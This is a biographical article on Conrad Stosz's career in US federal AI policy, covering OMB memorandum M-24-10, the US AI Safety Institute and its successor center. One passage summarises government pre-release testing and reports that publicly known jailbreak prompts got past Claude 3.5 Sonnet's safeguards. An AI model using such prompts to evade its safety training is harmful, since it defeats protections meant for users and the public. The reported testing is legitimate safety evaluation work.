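# Conrad Stosz: a career in US federal AI policy and independent AI evaluation

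## Education, industry and first government posts, to 2022

Conrad Stosz is a US specialist in artificial intelligence (AI) policy. He was director of AI at the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), then head of policy at the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body for testing advanced AI models. He is now Head of Governance at Transluce, a nonprofit lab that builds tools for examining how AI systems behave.

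The trade publication MeriTalk reported that Stosz joined OMB as a policy adviser in July 2022. Before that, he worked for start-ups, the Pentagon, the CIA and a congressional committee. The public record of those years consists of a one-paragraph official biography and a few short notices, mostly in the trade press, none of which gives dates for any of these earlier posts.

### Orders and advice

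OMB, part of the Executive Office of the President, is best known for assembling the president's annual budget request, for which it reviews every agency's spending request. It also oversees how agencies operate, including how they buy goods and manage their computer systems. The Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer (OFCIO), where Stosz became director of AI, is the part of OMB that sets technology policy.

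OMB issues much of that policy as numbered memoranda to the heads of agencies. M-24-10, the AI memorandum that Stosz worked on, was the tenth of fiscal year 2024. Agency heads have to treat these memoranda as instructions, because OMB acts for the president, their superior, and often under a statute that tells it to set the policy. OMB can also set deadlines and demand reports, and agencies must submit their budgets to it every year. A memorandum affects private companies only as suppliers to the agencies, and members of the public generally cannot go to court to enforce it.

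The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency of the Commerce Department, has a different job. Elham Tabassi, the head of its programme on trustworthy AI, told a congressional hearing that NIST's purpose is to promote American innovation and industrial competitiveness by advancing measurement. NIST employs scientists and has no power to compel AI companies, so following its guides to AI risk is voluntary. The AI Safety Institute, which was part of NIST, also lacked this power. In June 2025, NIST (2025) announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and serve as industry's main point of contact in the government.

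MeriTalk's 2024 report on Stosz's move to the institute includes an example of each kind of document. M-24-10 was binding on agencies, and Stosz wrote on LinkedIn that it had created "the first concrete requirements for protecting the public" when agencies use AI in high-risk ways. The institute's first draft guidance, from that July, offered voluntary "best practices" to companies that wanted to keep their models from deliberate misuse.

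NIST's voluntary guidance becomes compulsory when someone with authority requires its use. OMB, for example, has long required agencies to follow NIST's computer security standards, and a customer can write a NIST document into a contract. But NIST depends on others to make its guidance compulsory, and so did Stosz after he moved there from OMB.

### Degrees and start-ups

Stosz has a BA in international relations from Boston University and an MA in security studies from Georgetown University, according to GovExec's *Conrad Stosz Bio*, the official biography from his time as director of AI. Neither degree is technical, and the biography doesn't give a year for either.

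According to MeriTalk, he then spent more than six years in industry before entering the federal government. Some of that time may have overlapped with his studies. The official biography says he held "a number of leadership positions", managing teams of software engineers who built AI tools. Nextgov's *2023 Rising Star* (2023) profile adds that this was in a start-up setting. Neither account names an employer or a product, so it is unclear what the tools did or who bought them.

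The only clue is an award in the official biography, which mentions recognition from the Startup Exchange at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) as one of 25 "industry ready" start-ups with good prospects of growth. The Startup Exchange is part of MIT's corporate relations office and connects start-ups with large companies. The list is probably STEX25, which has a section on MIT Startup Exchange's *Startup Features* page, though the biography does not use that name. The award can only have gone to a company, though the biography's loose wording could suggest that Stosz himself received it. The biography does not name the company.

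On its fundraising page, Transluce has since referred to "his prior experience as a machine learning engineer", which suggests that he wrote and trained models himself. In the earlier accounts of his industry years, he managed the people who did. Both could be true, because six years is long enough to hold an engineering job and then a management one, and at a small company the same person often does both. His later work building data science tools for the CIA also supports Transluce's wording, since it is the only hands-on technical work in the official biography.

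Still, the earlier description deserves more weight because it dates from his time in the White House and is the more modest of the two. Transluce was relying on its team's credentials to raise money from donors, and its entry on Stosz also gets two details wrong. It omits "AI" from the name of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and it attaches OMB's policies on the government's high-risk uses of AI to his time at the center. The record supports the claim that he managed AI engineers and did some technical building, but only Transluce says he worked as a machine learning engineer.

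### The Pentagon and the CIA

MeriTalk gave the only figure for his early government service, a little less than four years of AI policy work split between the Pentagon and Congress. Counting back from July 2022 puts his entry into government in the second half of 2018 at the latest. He could have started earlier, because MeriTalk may have left out his CIA work, since the CIA is not part of the Defense Department and building software is not a policy role.

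One of the Pentagon posts was a policy fellowship with the Defense Innovation Board. In *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, Klare (2019) described the Board as an independent advisory arm of the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Legally, it is a federal advisory committee, a panel mostly of outsiders that studies a question and votes on recommendations. A small staff supports the panel, and a policy fellow would presumably have worked with that staff.

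The Defense Innovation Board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) for 31 October give a fair idea of the work. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the meeting, and the other voting members included the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson and the roboticist Daniela Rus. In about two hours they unanimously passed six sets of recommendations. These ranged from the shortage of technical staff to "zero trust", an approach to security that assumes an intruder may already be inside the network.

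The last vote was on ethical principles for military AI. The Board had spent a year on them, with public listening sessions, two practical exercises and 13 meetings of a working group inside the department. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* supporting document sets out five. People should remain responsible for what the department's AI systems do. The department should take deliberate steps against unintended bias, and its experts should understand how the systems work and be able to audit them. Each system should have a defined use and be tested for that use throughout its life. Members argued most at the meeting about the fifth principle, "governable", in a debate recorded in the minutes as the "off switch question". Under the written version, systems should be able to detect and avoid unintended harm, and a person or an automatic mechanism should be able to shut them down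 if they start to escalate.

The principles were not binding when the Board passed them, and became department policy only when Defense Secretary Mark Esper adopted them in February 2020.

No source connects Stosz to the principles. The minutes do not list him among the Board's staff or the people who signed up to attend, but the dates of his fellowship are unpublished, and he may have served before or after the meeting.

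One problem from the supporting document, how to define AI, came up again in his later work. In the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2019, Congress had given five overlapping descriptions of AI, including systems that learn from data and systems "designed to think or act like a human". The Board objected that each had its own faults and that together they made "an unwieldy definition". It wrote a shorter one, which covers techniques for performing a goal-oriented task and for reasoning in pursuit of it. OMB's M-24-10, issued five years later, used the act's five-part definition.

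At the CIA, Stosz built data science tools for the Open Source Enterprise, a unit of the agency's Directorate of Digital Innovation. The unit collects and analyses material that is in principle open to anyone, such as foreign broadcasts, newspapers and websites. There is far more of it than analysts can read, so software that sorts and searches it is valuable. What Stosz's tools did is not public.

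Nextgov's profile merges two of Stosz's early jobs, describing him as a Defense Innovation Board fellow who built software tools for the CIA unit. GovExec's biography lists the fellowship and the software work separately. That version is more likely, because the Board advises the Defense Department, and building software for an agency outside that department would be an odd assignment for one of its policy fellows. Nextgov also seems to have worked from the biography or something very close to it, since the profile's account of his White House job repeats the biography almost word for word. If so, the merger is probably a rewriting error, and the profile is not independent evidence about his early career.

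He was also an AI policy adviser in the Office of the Secretary of Defense. Smith (2024), in *OMB’s Director of AI Conrad Stosz Moves to NIST to Lead Policy*, gave the fullest description of this post, which covered data, digital infrastructure, privacy and civil liberties. Smith also wrote that he advised "the secretary of defense", but the biography says only that he worked in the Office of the Secretary. The office is a large headquarters staff with several under secretaries, and an adviser there might seldom or never brief the secretary in person.

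If MeriTalk's figure is right, Stosz was at the Pentagon while the Defense Department was still working out its basic rules for AI. The department had published an AI strategy in 2018. The 2019 act called for one senior official to coordinate its AI work. That official, the director of the new Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, also had to help develop ethical and legal policies for using AI in operations. There is no record of which of those policies, if any, Stosz advised on.

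### Intelligence oversight in the House

His remaining early post was on the staff of the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence. The committee oversees the US intelligence community and the Military Intelligence Program, the part of the defence budget that pays for intelligence in support of military operations. On an archived page, *Committee Assignments*, the committee counted 17 elements of the government in the intelligence community. Most of these agencies' work is secret, so the press and the public can check very little of it, and the committee and its Senate counterpart do much of the checking instead.

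According to the official biography, Stosz "oversaw a multi-billion dollar intelligence program" for the committee. Committee staff examine an agency's funding request, question its officials and advise members on what to authorise, but the agency runs the programme, so Stosz would have had no power to direct it. Nextgov changed "program" to "budget", which makes the job sound broader than it probably was. A programme is one of several blocks of intelligence spending and activity, which together came to more than $80 billion a year in this period. Neither source names the programme.

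He also developed legislation on AI, cybersecurity and geospatial intelligence, which is intelligence from satellite images, maps and other data about places. His biographies do not name any bill, section of a bill or committee report that he worked on. This is normal, because bills carry their sponsors' names and the staff who draft them rarely get public credit. The committee's main regular bill is the annual Intelligence Authorization Act, and the spending figures behind it are in a classified annex. Some of his work may therefore be published without his name or still be secret.

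The order of the House and Pentagon posts is uncertain. The biography lists the Pentagon adviser's job first, which would make it the later of the two if the biography runs backwards in time, as official ones often do. MeriTalk's phrase, "at the Defense Department and on Capitol Hill", reads more naturally as putting the Pentagon job earlier. He could have left either job for OMB.

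## Writing rules for the government's own use of AI, 2022 to 2024

When Stosz joined OMB as a policy adviser in July 2022, the office had not yet issued required guidance on how federal agencies should use AI. The AI in Government Act of 2020 and Executive Order 13960, which President Trump signed in December 2020, had both required OMB to write it. Agencies were still waiting in May 2023. The computer scientist Lynne Parker (2023), a former head of the White House's AI office, told a Senate committee that the lack of guidance was slowing responsible adoption.

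Stosz had become OMB's director of AI in March, two months before that hearing. On 4 May the White House announced that OMB would draft the missing policy and release it for public comment in the summer.

### From draft to memorandum

No public draft appeared over the summer, but Federal News Network reported that OMB sent a draft to agency technology leaders around the start of September and asked for comments by the 8th. The outlet's sources said it was a second version that simplified the requirements and dropped some passages on training staff.

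President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which gave tasks to many agencies, on 30 October 2023. Section 10.1 required OMB to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI within 150 days. OMB also had to convene a council of agency AI leaders, tell agencies how to list their uses of AI, and find a way to bring AI contracts into line with the guidance. Since a draft already existed, this part of the order probably described, in large part, a policy that Stosz's office had been working on for months. That would fit his statement on LinkedIn, quoted by MeriTalk, that he had the chance "to help shape" the order.

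OMB published its draft two days after the signing and took comments until 5 December. *A view from DC*, a column from IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, noted that OMB consults agencies closely but has seldom asked the public for comment. OMB received 208 written submissions and answered them in its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024).

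The final memorandum came out on 28 March 2024, 150 days after the order. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, later checked 13 of the order's requirements on AI management and hiring, including OMB's guidance, council and inventory instructions, and found all 13 fully implemented as of June 2024. That finding shows that OMB acted on time, but agencies still had six months before they had to follow the memorandum's main safeguards.

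### What M-24-10 required

The final text, OMB's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), gave every agency 60 days to name a chief AI officer. This official would coordinate the agency's use of AI and be responsible for both promoting it and managing its risks. Agencies could give the job to an existing official with enough expertise. The 24 major agencies also had to convene a governance board of senior officials. Under the draft, the deputy secretary would chair the board and the chief AI officer would be vice-chair.

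In December 2023, while the policy was still a draft, *The Top 10 Things Federal Technology Leaders Should Know* (Martorana and Stosz, 2023) explained why agencies that already had chief information, data and technology officers also needed chief AI officers. It argued that the new officers would do work the existing jobs didn't fully cover, such as reducing discrimination by algorithms and giving people a way to appeal when government AI harmed them. Clare Martorana was the federal chief information officer and ran the office where Stosz worked.

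Each agency also had to publish an inventory of its AI uses every year. From 2024, agencies had to mark the uses that affected people's rights or safety and describe how they were managing the risks. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies did not have to list individual uses, though the Defense Department still had to publish aggregate figures.

The memorandum's effect depended mostly on two definitions. AI was "rights-impacting" if its output was a principal basis for a decision or action about a particular person or organisation that had a legal or similarly significant effect on civil rights, equal opportunities or access to critical services. It was "safety-impacting" if its output produced an action, or was a principal basis for a decision, that could significantly affect human life or well-being, the environment, critical infrastructure or strategic assets. An appendix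 listed dozens of uses that agencies had to presume were covered, from controlling dams to identifying criminal suspects. A chief AI officer could overturn the presumption for a particular system, but only with a written risk assessment and a report to OMB within 30 days.

As Martorana and Stosz summarised the draft, AI was rights-impacting if its output served as "a basis" for a decision. The final version added the word "principal". Because officials usually weigh several factors, this gave agencies more room to argue that the software had been only one of them. The appendix limited the effect, because for the uses it listed, the AI only had to "control or significantly influence" the outcome.

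These tests applied to uses of AI, whatever the underlying model. Martorana and Stosz gave noise-cancelling headphones and auto-correct as examples of AI that would trigger no special duties. OMB gave the example of a program that summarises text, which needs very different testing if it is used on applications for veterans' benefits instead of news articles.

For AI in either category, an agency had to assess its likely benefits and risks, test it in realistic conditions and have someone outside the development team review the results. Once the system was running, the agency had to monitor it, review its risks at least once a year, train its operators and decide which actions needed human involvement. It also had to describe the system publicly in plain language.

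Agencies using rights-impacting AI also had to look for significant differences in its performance between demographic groups and correct those that caused unlawful discrimination or harmful bias. They had to consult affected communities, tell people when AI led to a decision against them, and offer human review and an opt-out where practicable.

At an IBM event during the comment period, Stosz called the draft "a baseline of absolute minimum thresholds", according to MeriTalk. He expected agencies to add to it as they learned the limits of particular technologies, using NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework and upcoming NIST guidance on generative AI.

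Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to follow the minimum practices or stop using the AI. OMB could grant a non-renewable extension of up to a year if the agency applied by mid-October and explained its interim safeguards. An agency's chief AI officer could waive a requirement after finding in writing that meeting it would increase overall risks to rights or safety or would unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer did not need OMB's permission for a waiver but had to report it within 30 days.

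The memorandum did not cover AI in national security systems, a legal category of computer systems used for military, intelligence and similar work. Intelligence agencies were exempt from the minimum practices even for their other systems. The memorandum also excluded basic research, and it covered applied research only when an agency was developing a particular application for itself.

### A diagnostic tool in a veterans' hospital

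Suppose a veterans' hospital wants software that reads chest scans and marks likely cancers. M-24-10 would apply, because the tool is not part of a national security system and using it on patients is not basic research. The appendix lists medical diagnosis under both safety-impacting and rights-impacting AI, so the hospital would have to follow both sets of practices.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) would first have to complete an impact assessment, naming a measurable benefit, such as finding tumours earlier, and explaining why AI suited the task better than the alternatives. It would also examine the training data, because a model trained mostly on young civilians might do badly on older veterans with decades of smoking or exposure to burn pits. If the vendor refused to share the data, the department would need at least a description good enough to judge whether the data suited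 the purpose.

The department would test the tool in conditions close to the hospital's own, with its scanners and radiologists. If it had no access to the model itself, it could still feed the tool scans and study the answers. It would compare error rates between groups, such as men and women, and consult veterans. An office that had not helped build the tool would then review the file.

After launch, the hospital would train radiologists to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion too readily. Switching to a different scanner might count as a significant change and require new tests. The hospital would tell patients that it was using AI and, where practicable, let them have a doctor read the scan without it. The department's chief AI officer could waive that opt-out if the human alternative would be less fair or cause undue hardship.

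If the hospital was already using the tool in March 2024 and could not finish the work by December, it would have to turn the tool off unless the department got an extension or a waiver. A waiver might be reasonable if turning the tool off while the hospital finished the work would leave more cancers undetected, because meeting the requirement could then increase the risk to patients. But the official judging that argument would work for the same department that wanted to keep the tool.

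### Objections and replies

Commenters on the draft had noticed this problem and proposed publishing waivers, limiting their duration or abolishing them. OMB kept waivers but required each chief AI officer to certify every year that they were still valid and to publish a summary with reasons. This made waivers easier for outsiders to criticise, but the agency alone decided on them, and a waiver could last indefinitely if the officer kept certifying it.

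Commenters objected more sharply to the national security exclusion. They feared that an agency could label a system as national security on slight grounds and so shield AI used for policing or immigration. OMB answered that the executive order forbade it to cover national security systems, and that federal law limits which systems can carry the label. OMB was right about its authority, but the same White House had issued the order only days before the draft, so the exclusion was still the administration's choice. OMB also largely failed to answer the commenters' question about systems with both security and civilian functions.

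Separate rules for national security systems followed in October 2024. According to the Arms Control Association's *Biden Sets AI Rules for National Security*, they prohibited some uses and set minimum practices, again with waivers, for high-impact uses and those affecting federal personnel. M-24-10 had no list of prohibited uses. Commenters had asked for one that included predictive policing and emotion recognition, but OMB declined, saying agencies already could not use AI whose benefits did not meaningfully outweigh its risks.

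OMB made concessions more often on the burden to agencies. It moved the deadline for the minimum practices from 1 August to 1 December, and promised shared templates and advice through the council of chief AI officers. Vendors objected that documenting huge training datasets was impractical and could expose trade secrets. OMB said a sufficient description would be acceptable, but refused to remove the topic because flawed training data affects how a system later performs.

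Some commenters wanted tougher enforcement, including budget cuts for agencies that disobeyed, but OMB would not commit to that. The penalty in the text was therefore losing the AI system, and agencies would largely judge their own compliance.

### The "first concrete requirements"

Trump's Executive Order 13960 already bound most civilian agencies before M-24-10, which complicates Stosz's claim that the memo's requirements came first. The order set out nine principles, including that AI should be lawful, accurate, reliable and regularly monitored. Agencies had to make inventories of their AI and plan to fix or retire any uses inconsistent with the principles.

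Agencies had a duty to stop bad uses before M-24-10, but the 2020 order gave officials no test to apply to a particular system. An agency could call its software "reliable" without measuring anything, and Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) described agencies' implementation of the order as weak and inconsistent. M-24-10 specified the uses covered, the tests required, the reviewer and the deadline.

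Individual agencies had also made their own concrete rules. Martorana and Stosz acknowledged in their article that some had already limited technologies such as facial recognition. In September 2023, for example, the Department of Homeland Security let US citizens decline face recognition for certain purposes outside law enforcement. The Pentagon had issued its directive on autonomous weapons even earlier.

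The claim is right if "first" means the first detailed safeguards for high-risk AI across the civilian government, which is probably what Stosz meant. The White House fact sheet *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024) went further, calling M-24-10 the "first government-wide binding requirements" on AI governance, innovation and risk management. That description is harder to defend because the 2020 order was also binding and covered governance.

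### His part in the work

Trade publications gave Stosz a larger role than he claimed. Smith wrote that Stosz "co-authored" the executive order and "penned" M-24-10, and MeriTalk reported that he "spearheaded" the administration's work on both. Stosz wrote that he had led work on federal AI policy at OMB, but he thanked "the wonderful team" that had made M-24-10 possible.

GovExec's *Biden's E.O. on AI*, the speakers' page for an event about the order, names some of that team. It lists Stosz with Martorana and two colleagues from the same office: Samantha Hubner, who worked on policy for using and buying AI, and Morgan Zimmerman, who worked on public transparency and on how agencies managed risk. Agency officials and the public commented on drafts, and OMB's director, Shalanda Young, signed the memorandum.

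Given his title and the dates, Stosz very likely led the staff work on M-24-10 for most of the year it took to produce. No published record shows which passages he wrote. The executive order covered much more than OMB's work, so "help shape" is the safer description of his role in it.

Nextgov gave him its Rising Star award in 2023 for developing policy on agencies' use of AI. The award profile credits him with work to improve public services while protecting people from AI's risks, but does not name the order or the memorandum.

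In his public remarks from the period, he treated adoption and protection as parts of the same job, much as the memorandum did. He and Martorana advised agencies to assess the risks of particular generative AI services and limit access where necessary, instead of banning them all. In April 2024, the month he began a temporary assignment at NIST, he told the GovernmentDX conference that many organisations still had "pretty foundational data challenges" that would keep them from adopting AI. As quoted in MeriTalk's *Feds*, he also saw "a lot of progress" and expected the new chief AI officers to remove barriers to sharing and improving data.

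### Replacement by M-25-21

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. As Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* explained, the revocation did not cancel what agencies had done under the order, so M-24-10 stayed in force. On 23 January Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which started a review of the inherited policies.

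OMB replaced M-24-10 on 3 April 2025 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*. The minimum practices in M-24-10 had been in force for four months, and an agency with a full one-year extension never had to meet them.

The new administration complained about the burden on agencies. In a release from the White House (2025), Greg Barbaccia of OFCIO, Stosz's former office, blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for a widening gap in agencies' adoption of AI. Agencies had been preparing for M-24-10 since 2024, which may have taken some of their time, but its rules had applied too briefly to explain much of the gap.

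M-25-21 kept much of the old structure, partly because the 2020 act requires OMB to issue guidance of this kind. It retained chief AI officers, governance boards, public inventories and compliance plans. It merged the two categories of risky AI into one, "high-impact AI", but kept the "principal basis" test.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Testing and impact assessment | Yes | Yes |
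| Independent review | Yes | Yes, within the impact assessment |
| Monitoring, training and human oversight | Yes | Yes |
| Comparison of performance between demographic groups | Yes, for rights-impacting AI | No separate duty, but monitoring covers possible breaches of civil rights law |
| Notice to people after an adverse decision | Yes, for rights-impacting AI | Not a minimum practice |
| Human review or appeal | Yes, for rights-impacting AI, where practicable | Yes, when appropriate |
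| Opt-out | Yes, for rights-impacting AI, where practicable | Only in pilots, when possible |
| Pilot projects | No general exemption | Exempt if limited in scale and duration and certified by the chief AI officer |
| Deadline for minimum practices | 1 December 2024 | 3 April 2026 |

The veterans' hospital would still have to test and monitor its scan reader, because the new list of high-impact uses includes patient diagnosis. But its patients would lose the general right to ask for a reading without AI. The new list leaves out other uses that were on the old one, including protecting election integrity, detecting emotions and monitoring students online. Agencies must still apply the safeguards to these uses if they meet the general definition of high-impact, but agencies no longer start by presuming that they do.

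M-25-21 also told agencies to let trained officials accept risks "at the lowest appropriate level". An official who decides that a listed use is not actually high-impact now notifies the chief AI officer, who had to make that decision personally under M-24-10. M-25-21 kept waivers, with the same grounds, annual certification and public summaries.

The April 2026 deadline has passed, and it is unclear how many high-impact uses met it and how many continued under waivers. In a 2026 assessment, the Federation of American Scientists described M-25-21 as more flexible and driven by the agencies. The federation had earlier found that agencies and vendors struggled to follow the AI guidance on top of ordinary procurement rules, especially when working out at what point in a purchase to assess a system's risks.

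## The US AI Safety Institute and its successor, 2024 to 2025

M-24-10 covered only agencies' own use of AI. In 2023 the federal government had no office whose main job was to test the most advanced models, so the Biden administration created the US AI Safety Institute. Vice President Kamala Harris announced it at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, according to CDO Magazine's *US AI Safety Institute Welcomes Elizabeth Kelly as Its First Director* (2024).

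### A testing body without legal powers

MeriTalk traced the institute to Executive Order 14110. The Commerce Department's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* gives a slightly different account, in which President Biden directed NIST to set it up, partly to help the department carry out its tasks under the order. The difference mattered in January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order but the institute remained in place.

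No statute protected the institute. In July 2024 a Senate committee approved a bill to write the institute into law, but Congress did not pass it. A commerce secretary could therefore rename the institute or change its mission with an announcement, as Howard Lutnick did a year later.

The institute could not demand access to a model, delay its release or fine its developer. The Washington Times (2024) described the institute's job as giving technical guidance to regulators. The executive order required developers to report on their largest training runs and the results of their safety tests, but a different part of the Commerce Department handled those reports.

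Putting the institute in NIST may have made companies more willing to show it unreleased models, since NIST's scientists couldn't punish a company. But it also meant that any company could refuse, or stop cooperating later. The institute was also small, with up to $10 million from Congress for fiscal year 2024.

The institute's first director was Elizabeth Kelly, a White House economic adviser whom a senior colleague called a "driving force" behind the executive order. Elham Tabassi of NIST became chief technology officer. NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute*, dated 16 April 2024, announced five more members of the leadership team. The best known in AI research was Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, who would design and run tests of advanced models. Christiano had led a team at OpenAI and helped develop reinforcement learning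 from human feedback, a method of training models on people's judgements of the models' answers.

Mark Latonero, who had worked on the executive order at another White House office, took charge of international work. Rob Reich, a political scientist at Stanford, would deal with civil society groups. Adam Russell became chief vision officer and Mara Campbell acting chief operating officer and chief of staff.

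### Head of policy

Stosz arrived that same month on a temporary assignment from OMB. The April announcement does not mention him or a head of policy, so the position was probably either new or vacant. On 15 August he wrote on LinkedIn that he had taken it full-time. MeriTalk, Smith and CDO Magazine's *OMB’s Director of AI Conrad Stosz Joins NIST AI Safety Institute* (2024) reported the move within ten days, but all three relied on his LinkedIn post and so do not independently confirm it.

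Stosz wrote that he was excited to work with scientists to "push the boundaries of AI testing and evaluation" and to help make AI "safe, secure, and trustworthy for everyone", a phrase that echoes the title of Executive Order 14110. Neither Stosz nor the trade reports named a project or described his duties. The institute could not make rules, so its head of policy presumably worked on its guidance, its agreements with companies and its dealings with Congress and other agencies.

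The institute did most of its best-known work between July and December 2024. None of the biographies or trade reports about Stosz connects him with any of the four projects described below. His title and dates at the institute make a role in some of them likely but do not show what he did.

### Guidance on misuse

The institute published its draft guidance on the misuse of "dual-use foundation models" in July 2024, while Stosz was still on temporary assignment. These are large general-purpose models that people could use to cause serious harm, such as by making a biological weapon or breaking into computer networks.

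The draft set out seven objectives for developers. A developer should predict how people might misuse the model it plans to build, and decide in advance how much risk it will accept. It should protect the model from theft, because a thief could remove its safeguards. It should then measure the risk, release the model only once that risk is under control, watch for misuse afterwards, and publish information about its methods.

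For example, a company planning a model that is good at biology could first test its existing model on laboratory troubleshooting questions. If that model already came close to helping a novice make a pathogen, the company would have reason to prepare stronger safeguards before training the new one. Under the draft, the company would also have to ask whether its tests were realistic, since a weak test can make a dangerous model look harmless.

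The approach was less suited to companies that publish their models' weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. Anyone can run a copy of such a model, and the developer cannot monitor its use or withdraw it. The institute's second draft, in January 2025, focused more on open models and on the extra risk a model adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools.

Of the four projects, this one most resembles Stosz's earlier work, because he had just spent a year on another document about testing AI and managing its risks. MeriTalk mentioned the draft in its report on his appointment but did not credit him with it.

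### Agreements and joint tests

Two weeks after Stosz announced his new post, the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The agreements gave it access to each company's major new models before and after release and provided for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. Kelly had told MeriTalk she expected testing to begin within months "because of the commitments that we've gotten from the leading companies". Insurance Journal's *AI Safety Institute Director Leaves Role* (2025) lists the agreements among the work Kelly oversaw. As head of policy, Stosz could well have helped negotiate them, but no published account identifies the negotiators.

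The institute carried out its first joint tests with the UK AI Safety Institute on two models. The first was an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they tested before its release in October 2024. Their findings, published in November, covered the model's abilities in biology, cyberattacks, and software and AI development, and how well its safeguards resisted attempts to get round them. In December they published findings on OpenAI's o1, which covered the same three kinds of ability but not safeguards.

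For part of its cyber testing, the US institute used 40 public puzzles in which the model had to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 13 (32.5%), and the best of the earlier models used for comparison solved 14. A difference of one puzzle is almost no evidence of which model was better at hacking. o1 solved 18, a clearer improvement, including three cryptography puzzles that none of the comparison models had solved.

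The safeguard results were worse for Anthropic. The US institute tried publicly known "jailbreaks", prompts written to make a model ignore its safety training, and most of them worked on the version of Claude's built-in safeguards it tested. Researchers had also bypassed the safeguards on other companies' models in the same way.

Both institutes called their findings preliminary. They had limited time, and a model that fails a task may succeed with better tools or instructions, so a low score cannot show that a model is safe. The tests did show that a government body could examine a leading company's model before its release and publish an unflattering result afterwards, but only with the company's permission.

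Stosz is less likely to have worked directly on testing than on any other part of the institute's work. Christiano was responsible for designing and conducting the tests, which required specialists in biology and computer security.

### The international network

Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Its members first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November, with the United States as chair. The other members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

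A shared network could save each country from inventing its own tests, and developers from facing ten incompatible ones. Before the meeting, its members jointly ran the same tests on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They found that small differences in how each team set up a test could change the score, so governments have a practical reason to agree on methods before comparing results.

Kelly told MeriTalk that the meeting would bring in civil society, universities and companies as well as governments, and that hosting it reflected US leadership. Latonero was responsible for the work with foreign institutes. Stosz may have helped prepare the US position, but the reports on his career do not mention the network.

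### From "safety" to "standards"

Kelly left on 5 February 2025, about two weeks after Trump took office. NIST had only an acting director, Craig Burkhardt, and Axios (2025) reported that Trump had not yet nominated a permanent one. The institute was left out of the AI summit in Paris that month, according to Axios's *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025).

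Later in February, news outlets reported that NIST was about to dismiss hundreds of recent hires, which alarmed AI safety groups. The institute was barely a year old, so recent hires made up much of its staff. Meyer (2025), in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration’s reported targeting of standards agency*, concluded that the institute was "effectively done for". That proved wrong, although losing specialists could still have damaged it.

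At the end of May, the administration planned to keep "safety" in the name. A source described to Axios a draft announcement that left the institute with largely the same responsibilities. Lutnick dropped the word on 3 June, when he announced the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Lutnick's stated reason was that "censorship and regulations" had for too long restricted innovators in the name of national security. He said the new center would help US companies innovate while checking that their systems were secure. This was a weak criticism of the institute, which had never had the power to regulate or censor anyone.

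A better argument would have been that lawmakers might give the institute's guidance legal force. A 2024 California bill, for instance, would have required developers of the largest models to consider it. The governor vetoed the bill, but a company worried about regulation still had some reason to care what the institute wrote.

NIST's current web page for the center, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, uses a newer name but lists tasks that closely follow those in the June 2025 announcement. Much of the list continues the institute's work: voluntary agreements with developers, guidelines on measuring and improving security, and tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The center is also industry's main contact in government, a role that builds on the institute's. A national security memorandum that Biden signed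 in October 2024 had made the institute the main contact for developers who volunteered their models for testing.

The larger changes were to the center's priorities and its work abroad. Smith had described the institute's concerns as national security, public safety and civil rights. Under its list, CAISI is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" to national security, and civil rights are not on the list. This narrowed the center's purpose more than its testing, since the joint tests of Claude and o1 had not covered discrimination either.

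The center also had to assess foreign AI systems, including whether they contained "backdoors" or served as channels for foreign influence, and to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The institute had invited other governments to develop common methods for judging AI risks. The center could still do that, but it also had instructions to argue against some of the rules those governments might base on the results.

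People outside government disagreed about how much had changed. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, MacKenzie, writing for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, welcomed the decision as a continuation of the "core mission under a new name". In *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*, Stanciuc (2026) considered the renaming "more than cosmetic" and saw it as part of a wider effort to loosen federal oversight. MacKenzie's view is the better description of the testing programme, and Stanciuc's of the change in priorities.

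There was also some doubt about how much testing the center should do itself. In July 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, said that once NIST had produced standards, companies could "do all the evals that they ever imagined", FedScoop reported. But the center kept running its own evaluations, including one of GLM-5.2, a model the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026.

By October 2026 the center had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). Terrill (2026) reported in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* that the new name matches the federal government's adoption of "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", and that some experts consider the new term more aspirational than accurate.

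### Was Stosz acting director?

Stosz's later biographies describe him as a former head of the center, but both known statements come from his present employer, Transluce. The event page for its *AI Evaluator Forum* lists him as "former Acting Director of the U.S. Center for AI Standards and Innovation". Transluce's fundraising page states that he "previously led" the center, but neither page gives dates.

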